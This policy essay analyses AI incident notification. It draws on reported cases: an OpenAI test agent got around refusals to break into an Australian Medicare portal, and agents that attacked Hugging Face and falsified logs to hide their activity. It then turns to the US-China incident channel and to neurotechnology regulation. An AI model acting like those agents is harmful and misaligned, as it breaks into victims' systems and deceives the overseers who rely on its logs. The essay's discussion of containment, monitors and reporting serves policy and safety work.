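Companies' duties to report incidents are weak in the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers. According to Lee and Hedlin's opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord sets no reporting deadline. The Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Either government could therefore fail to warn the other of an incident because no company had reported it.

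### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact low.

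The following dates come mainly from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these messages day by day.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
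| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the national cyber agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

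Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, 84 days apart. But the break-in happened when it was 18 June in California and already 19 June in Australia, so the gap was 83 days in either country's time.

OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, and noticed only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. It took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

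An international duty would have made the most difference at the notification step. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the incident, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. If Services Australia had then taken as long to act as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August. The agent would still have seen the files, but other intruders would have had less time to use the same weakness.

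The duty would also have to specify where the notice goes. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the AI Safety Institute heard about the incident eight days after staff found the email. A named contact on duty around the clock would have removed the first delay, but only Australia could fix the second.

Better containment could have prevented the incident, although cutting off the agent's internet access would have made its research task impossible. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that the site's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. A separate monitor could have ended the run when the agent tried to force its way in after being refused.

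### Hugging Face

In the attack on Hugging Face, the victim raised the alarm before the operator knew it was responsible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers the main events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents under test attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
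| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |

A duty to notify would have changed little, because OpenAI didn't know its agents had carried out the attack until after Hugging Face had told the public about it. A duty to help trace attacks would have been more useful. A victim could send the times and other traces of an attack to a central contact, and every frontier developer would then have 24 hours to search its logs. If Hugging Face had sent such a request on 16 July, OpenAI might have identified its agents on 17 July instead of three days later.

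Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American law could have imposed that duty on OpenAI without any treaty. But a victim doesn't know at first whose agents are involved. An international rule would let it ask Chinese developers the same question, and a quick reply that the agents weren't theirs could keep a government from blaming the wrong country.

Keeping logs isn't enough to preserve evidence if agents can alter them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the incident and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Operators therefore also need to keep a second copy of the logs where the agents can't change it.

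A sandbox the agents could not escape would have prevented this attack too, and the case for containment is simpler than in the Medicare case because these agents had no reason to reach another company's systems. Earlier detection might also have helped. The Medicare break-in happened 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and if OpenAI had noticed it at once, it would have been warned that its test agents were breaking into real systems. It is impossible to know whether the company would then have changed the July test.

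### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US-China incident channel is meant for cases like these and worse ones. American and Chinese negotiators proposed it before the September summit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. It would let each country warn the other about a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, and explain an action by one of its own autonomous systems that might look like an attack.

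The summit's published result was much shorter. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times, has one sentence on the channel, containing only a promise to establish it. China's foreign ministry also announced the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

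InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that neither announcement gave a start date, defined an incident or listed the information to share. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country would use the channel to tell the other promptly about serious incidents involving "its" models. He said the governments were still creating the channel, according to the Russian-language Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). His wording leaves a gap for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may not know about the attack or regard the model as China's responsibility.

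A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Shenzhen meeting two days later ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and brought no visible progress on either point. The channel was therefore probably not operating at the end of November, though officials may have been testing it privately.

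### What the hotline and the nuclear convention settled

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it opened ten weeks later. It used a pair of teleprinter connections rather than a telephone. The agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader. The US-China channel was about nine weeks old at the end of November, so it wasn't yet late by that standard, but the 1963 agreement had settled the practical details when it was signed.

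Leaders decided whether and when to use the hotline, which suits a crisis they already know about. It would not have helped with the Medicare break-in, which for months only a company knew about, if anyone did.

In April 1986, Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, giving the time, place and nature of the accident, and then send updates. Every party names a contact that is always available.

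The United States and China both belong to this convention, so each has already accepted such a duty for one technology. But AI incidents can be harder to detect than nuclear accidents. A reactor's location is known, and neighbours can detect fallout with their own instruments, so a state gains little by staying silent. An AI agent may leave no trace that the victim recognises, and its operator could be anywhere, so a rule for AI must do more to make operators look for incidents. The nuclear convention also makes notification voluntary for accidents with weapons, and states would probably treat military AI similarly.

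### A trigger that officials could use

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should set off an alert. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's.

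Both tests are useful if they lead to different deadlines. A draft could contain these elements:

| Element | Urgent notice | Standard notice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An AI system threatens lives or an essential service, is beyond its operator's control, or does something another state could mistake for an attack | An AI system enters non-public systems of a government or essential service without permission, even if it does little harm |
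| Affected state | Every state where harm has happened or seems likely; all parties if the operator can't tell | The state whose systems the AI entered |
| Deadline | 6 hours after the operator has good reason to suspect an incident | 72 hours after the same point |
| Minimum content | What happened and when, whether it continues, what the recipient should do now, and a contact on duty | What happened and when, which systems it affected, what the operator has done, and how certain it is |

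The deadline should run from when a company first suspects an incident, because a company allowed to confirm every fact first can take weeks. It should also cover the full time the report takes to reach the foreign government. If the company had 72 hours to tell its own government and that government had another 72 to pass the report on, the foreign government could wait six days. The simplest solution is for the company to notify both governments at once.

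The severity test keeps the number of notices manageable. If one in ten million agent runs led to a reportable break-in, each billion runs would produce 100 notices, which a small office could handle. A rule that covered every unexpected action might produce millions of notices.

Officials need a way to raise the most serious incidents beyond technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Specialists can handle the other notices, perhaps in the existing safety institutes, as Triolo suggests.

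### How many countries have arrangements in place

The most detailed survey of national preparations is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, which the organisation's staff wrote with researchers from three Chinese institutions. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, companies that reporting rules would affect.

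The writing group rated 24 countries, including the United States, China and Australia, on 22 indicators of readiness for non-military AI risks. For each indicator, it asked several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires incident reports, and looked for answers in public documents up to 31 August 2026. It then placed each country in one of five tiers, from S down to D. The report describes countries in the top two tiers, S and A, as having "relatively stable arrangements".

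| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 (25%) |

These percentages are shares of a sample, not of all the world's countries. The countries were chosen partly for how much information they publish, and each one changes a result by four percentage points. A "no" means researchers found no evidence, so a country with secret or poorly published arrangements may be rated too low. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU law.

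The label of the cross-border indicator is also broader than its questions. They cover membership of emergency networks, information-sharing arrangements that include AI, joint safety notices and multinational exercises, but not whether a country has a legal duty to warn another. The 29% is therefore not the share of countries that would have to tell a neighbour about an AI accident.

The ratings exclude general cybersecurity rules, but Australia handled the Medicare break-in mainly through its cybersecurity staff. Some countries may therefore cope better than their ratings imply. Even so, 16 countries monitor risks and only six have stable reporting arrangements, which suggests that many governments watch for AI risks without a dependable way to learn what has gone wrong inside a company.

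### Why companies and states keep quiet

A company that reports an incident may lose customers and face lawsuits or prosecution. In Australia, a government taskforce is considering whether OpenAI's agent broke the law, and other companies will notice that the investigation followed OpenAI's own disclosure. Companies also have better reasons to wait, because an early report may be wrong and a public one may reveal a weakness before the victim has repaired it.

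Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. If it does, the company pays the $10 million plus a fine for concealment. Hiding is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $40 million, because 0.2 × (10 + 40) = 10. If the law reduced the cost of a prompt report to $5 million, for instance by barring courts from treating the report as an admission of fault, a fine above $15 million would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why limited legal protection for prompt reports works well alongside penalties for silence. The protection shouldn't cover liability for the harm itself, or victims would lose their compensation.

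Governments have their own reasons to keep incidents quiet. An alert could reveal what an unreleased model can do, or give a rival an argument for tighter chip controls. Officials also like to control the timing of bad news. During the Medicare case, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. A short silence can protect a system during repairs, but an open-ended one keeps other possible victims from checking their own systems. An agreement could allow confidentiality for, say, 30 days after the first notice, and extend it only while repairs continue.

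Triolo thinks how long an incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. That favours short notices with instructions for the recipient and no details of the model's design. The World Internet Conference also proposes common reporting forms, specialist contacts in each country, the sharing of near misses, and joint exercises. Exercises would be an easy place for Washington and Beijing to start, because neither side would have to admit to a real accident. Officials could send each other a fictional alert about a hospital blackout, for example, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

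## Applying the same steps to neurotechnology

The steps that led to an agreement about grid-hacking models also work for neurotechnology, but they lead to rules about people and products instead of chips. The rules' scope should depend on what the devices can do now, which is less than "mind reading" implies.

### What current devices can do

*Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* divides neurotechnologies into those that record activity in the nervous system, those that stimulate it, and those that do both. Electroencephalography (EEG), for example, records the brain's electrical activity, usually through sensors on the scalp. Deep brain stimulation sends small currents through electrodes implanted in the brain. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a machine, and some BCIs also send signals back.

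Medical devices are the most capable neurotechnologies. Deep brain stimulation can relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and BCIs can let paralysed patients control machines or their own muscles, according to a brochure by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO. *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025) describes a 2024 demonstration in which a man who couldn't move any part of his body used a BCI to answer questions from a conference audience in his own voice. One demonstration doesn't show how well such a system works in daily use or for other patients.

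Consumer headsets record from outside the skull, so their signals are weaker and less precise. The Insight, an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, gives users performance scores, detects facial expressions and responds to simple "mental commands", according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. Other home devices pass a weak current through the scalp. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino cite research showing that this current spreads beyond the area under the electrodes, and that its effects vary widely between people and may last longer than users expect.

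Reading someone's private thoughts or predicting their intentions remains speculative. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues place both in science fiction or early laboratory work.

### How AI interprets neural signals

A sensor measures voltages, not words or moods. Software removes interference from blinks, muscles and nearby electrical equipment. To train the system, the user repeats known tasks many times, such as imagining moving the left hand and then the right. A machine-learning model learns which patterns go with each task, then estimates from new recordings which task the user is doing. A speech system works similarly with sounds or words, and may add a language model to choose the most likely sentence.

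The labels are often less reliable than the pattern matching. Suppose a company trains a "concentration" score on recordings of people solving puzzles and people resting. The score then measures how closely a recording resembles puzzle-solving. Someone listening carefully to a colleague might get a low score, and more recordings of puzzles wouldn't fix that. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that correctly predicts missed appointments but attributes them to low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport.

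### What a secure device leaves open

Suppose a company sells a headset that nobody can hack and stores the recordings where nobody can steal them. People can still be harmed in four ways, which only partly match the five routes to harm for AI.

A device's maker can misuse the recordings. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, sued Emotiv over his Insight headset. According to Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, he had to accept the company's terms to make full use of the device. Without a paid account, he couldn't export his own recordings, which stayed in Emotiv's cloud. He said the company kept brain data for research after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had consented, and that its research data were anonymous, encrypted and separate from users' personal details. Even if all of that was true, Emotiv still had the recordings and decided what to do with them.

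Employers and governments can pressure people to wear a device. A headset that detects tiredness could prevent lorry crashes, but if drivers who refuse it get fewer shifts, a driver's signature on a consent form is weak evidence of free agreement. Encryption doesn't keep the tiredness score from the employer, who is its intended recipient. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* recommends giving support staff only minimal indicators and never reusing raw EEG for discipline or productivity scoring. A lorry driver's supervisor, for example, might see only an alert that the driver needs a break.

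A company can also sell its product, or process its recordings, in a country with weak rules. A ban in one country then protects only the people there, and it may not protect those who order a headset from abroad.

The last problem is dependence on foreign suppliers. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, warns that a country relying on foreign BCI chips or cloud services also imports their security flaws. The supplier could also stop providing updates, perhaps on its government's orders. A hospital can replace a foreign chatbot in a few weeks, but replacing foreign implants means operating on every patient who has one.

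Racing is less of a concern for neurotechnology than for AI. A country that secretly breaks a rule on headsets is unlikely to gain a decisive lead over its rivals, so inspectors have more time to find the violation. It might gain customers and data, which makes losing access to foreign markets a plausible penalty.

### What to restrict and who could check

Compute thresholds are almost useless for neurotechnology. An invented example is a fairly large signal-reading model with 100 million weights, trained on 10 billion short pieces of recording. By the rule of thumb used for language models, training it would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about four hours, and the total is less than a millionth of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A model that needed a thousand times more compute would still be far below the threshold. The chip controls described earlier also target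 much larger amounts of computing power.

Inspecting data centres wouldn't help much either. A headset with five sensors that each take 128 two-byte readings a second produces about 37 megabytes in an eight-hour working day, which fits on a phone. Counting the chips in a data centre also wouldn't show whether an employer had forced anyone to wear the headset. The rules therefore have to cover the data, the wearer's consent, the uses and the approval of devices.

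| Rule covers | Example | How to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The maker may not sell recordings | Examine what the device sends; audit storage and contracts | Hidden copies; models that have already learned from the data |
| Consent | Workers may refuse without penalty | Compare the pay and shifts of those who refuse | Unspoken pressure |
| Uses | No monitoring of political opinions | Complaints, whistleblowers, purchasing records | Secret use by the state |
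| Device approval | The maker must show that a device is safe before selling it | Review trials; stop unapproved devices at customs | Products that the maker doesn't market as medical |

Keeping recordings on the wearer's own device makes the first rule easier to follow. The maker can then improve its software by collecting only model changes from each device. But *Closed-loop cognitive state control* notes that this alone doesn't prevent someone from inferring information about users from those changes.

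Most of these checks are jobs for data protection authorities, labour inspectors, medical regulators and customs officers. Without creating a new inspectorate, an international agreement could give them common standards and help them enforce one another's orders against foreign companies. It could also require a maker that discovers a dangerous fault in an implant to warn regulators in every affected country at the same time.

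### What existing instruments require

Implants already face fairly strict rules. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* lists the EU's medical device regulation and two international codes of research ethics among the rules that apply to trials. Oversight of consumer products is much weaker. General privacy law applies in many countries, so Lennon goes too far in writing that manufacturers of wearable devices are free to sell the data without restriction. But *Mental privacy* reports that the law often doesn't class neural data from consumer products as sensitive.

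The first international standard for neurotechnology was the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The recommendation's nine principles include safety assessment, protection of brain data and preparation for misuse. The OECD asks governments and companies to prevent discrimination based on brain data in employment and insurance. The recommendation isn't binding and deals mainly with health. The OECD told one of its committees to report on implementation within five years, and the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) offers governments practical help.

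UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology covers more uses. Member states adopted it in Samarkand in November 2025, and Smedley (2025) gives 12 November as the date it entered into force. That phrase makes it sound like a treaty, but it is guidance and creates no binding duties. The brochure from the national commissions for UNESCO summarises what the text asks of governments:

- Workers should decide jointly with employers whether to introduce neurotechnology, and each worker should have to opt in and be able to opt out at any time.
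- Schools and parents shouldn't use it to improve the performance of healthy children.
- Earbuds and glasses with neural sensors should have a simple way to opt out.
- Nobody should use neurotechnology for social control or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states".

The Recommendation also covers eye movements, heart rate and other data that can reveal a mental state without recording the brain. Otherwise, an employer could replace an EEG headset with a watch and draw similar conclusions. But a state could still pass a surveillance law and claim to comply, because the Recommendation calls for either the person's explicit agreement or "a legal basis" for collecting neural data. Critics of the law could argue that the surveillance was arbitrary, but the Recommendation provides no court to hear their case.

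Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that the text may still influence later laws, just as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. UNESCO plans to help governments assess their readiness and the effects of particular uses. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) announced the brochure in March as part of the follow-up. Governments now have to turn the guidance into national policy, but they face no penalty if they don't.

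Chile has gone further in binding law. Its 2021 constitutional amendment requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and "the information derived from it". In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy, and ordered the company to delete his data. It also told the health and customs authorities to make sure the headset's sale and use complied with Chilean law.

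The health authority then concluded in 2024 that the Insight wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use rather than for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School points out that this leaves no clear regulator for the scores and profiles such a headset produces. A bill to fill in the details has passed the Senate, but in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing from experts about it. Elsewhere, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has amended its constitution, and Colorado, California and Montana have added neural data to their privacy laws.

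Evidence of export controls on brain-computer interfaces is weak. Carter writes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security increasingly restricts exports of advanced neurotechnology hardware, but cites only a university's guidance from 2022. A designer would need to check the Bureau's current list before assuming that a particular device requires a licence.

### The dispute over neurorights

"Neurorights" are proposed or existing rights that specifically protect the brain and mind. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who founded a group that campaigns for them, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the Emotiv ruling was "a real foot in the door".

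Supporters argue that ordinary data law doesn't fit neural data well. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues observe that a neural recording may reveal more in ten years than it does today. They compare it to old tissue samples, which hospitals collected before anyone could identify donors from the tissue alone. They also argue that data law deals with separate pieces of information and does not adequately address the picture of a person's mind that a company could build from them.

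Critics reply that existing rights already cover these harms. A company that sells brain recordings invades privacy, and a state that forces brain stimulation on someone violates bodily integrity. *Cognitive frontiers* lists treaty rights that neurotechnology could affect, including privacy, freedom of thought and freedom from discrimination. Stanford Law School reports that some commentators on the Emotiv case also think ordinary privacy and data law could have justified much of the ruling.

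The critics seem right about the deletion order. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues themselves say that the court could have treated neural data as sensitive under the existing law, much as European lawyers did with genetic data before the law mentioned it. Supporters have a better case on scores and profiles, where the law's protection is less clear, but Chile's new constitutional wording didn't settle that question either. Headset users lack a rule on who may use a concentration score and which regulator hears complaints. A legislature can write that rule into ordinary privacy law without creating a new human right.

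### Cognitive sovereignty and state monitoring

Carter thinks the gap is a matter of national security as well as privacy. She defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity of a state or individual to protect neural processes from unauthorised outside influence. She uses Singapore as a test case because it has strong regulators.

Suppose an attacker takes over a BCI and makes a power-station operator slightly more willing to take risks. On Carter's reading, Singapore's data law would address a leak or a stolen identity, its medical regulator would look for physical injury or misdiagnosis, and its cyber agency would look for damage to essential networks and equipment. If the data stayed private, the operator felt no pain and the network kept running, the attack could go unnoticed under all three.

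Her evidence is statutes and agencies' mandates. She doesn't test a device or report an attack, so her argument assumes that somebody could change a person's judgement in this way without anyone noticing. The legal gap may also be narrower than she says. Much of her case about data law depends on guidance for biometric data, such as fingerprints, but personal-data laws usually cover any information about an identifiable person. Breaking into the device would probably also be a computer crime. Her argument is stronger when the maker designs a product to influence its users, because then nobody has broken in.

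Some of Carter's remedies would help in either case. She wants security experts to attack devices before they go on sale and suggests that Singapore align its standards with those of Switzerland and the EU. A manufacturer would probably follow one demanding standard for all three markets to avoid maintaining different software for each.

Another proposal is much riskier. Carter wants an emergency team to watch for changes in "population-level neural affect", roughly the emotional state of large groups, that might reveal a foreign campaign. To recognise an unusual change, the team would need brain-derived data from many people in ordinary times. It would also struggle to tell a foreign campaign from a domestic cause, such as public anger about a new tax. A government with such a system could follow how its citizens reacted to an election or a protest, which is close to the social control that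 UNESCO's text rejects.

Carter acknowledges that treating the mind as infrastructure could lead to excessive state monitoring. The team could avoid much of that danger by collecting reports of altered software, unexpected commands and faulty devices, without receiving anyone's brain data.

### Models of a person's mind

People can use software to make claims about someone's mind without a brain sensor. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "cognitive digital twin" for a model of a particular person's thinking that others use to predict or simulate that person, or that acts on the person's behalf. Such a model might learn from emails, medical notes, sleep data and phone use.

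In one hypothetical case, a clinic tests possible treatments on a model of a patient called Diego before changing his care. If Diego says that involving his family would hurt him but the model predicts that it would help, the therapist has to decide which to believe. In another, a designer called Maya has a digital twin that answers messages and attends meetings for her. It agrees to deadlines that she would have questioned, and her colleagues treat its promises as hers.

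EU law covers parts of both cases by giving people rights over their personal data and some protection against decisions made entirely by machines. But Diego's therapist makes the final decision, so that protection may not apply even if the simulation strongly influenced the decision. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore propose regulating earlier, when an institution begins to rely on a model's inferences about someone's mind. For high-risk uses, they propose separate consent for collecting data, building the model, running simulations and letting the model act. People could challenge the inferences and have the model retired, and messages from a twin would carry a label.

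The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and describes its own term as "slightly speculative". It doesn't show that current software can simulate a patient well enough to guide treatment. But its concern applies whether or not the simulation is accurate. A clinic could trust a poor model, and an advertiser could use an accurate one to find when someone is easiest to persuade.

The proposal is hardest to apply to what Bonagiri and colleagues call a "shadow twin", a model of a person that somebody builds without that person's knowledge. A company in one country could buy data about people in another and test political messages on models of them. Those people can't withhold consent or challenge a model they don't know exists. An international rule would have to place the duty on the companies that sell the data and on those that build or use the models, and give regulators in the affected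 country a way to demand the companies' records.
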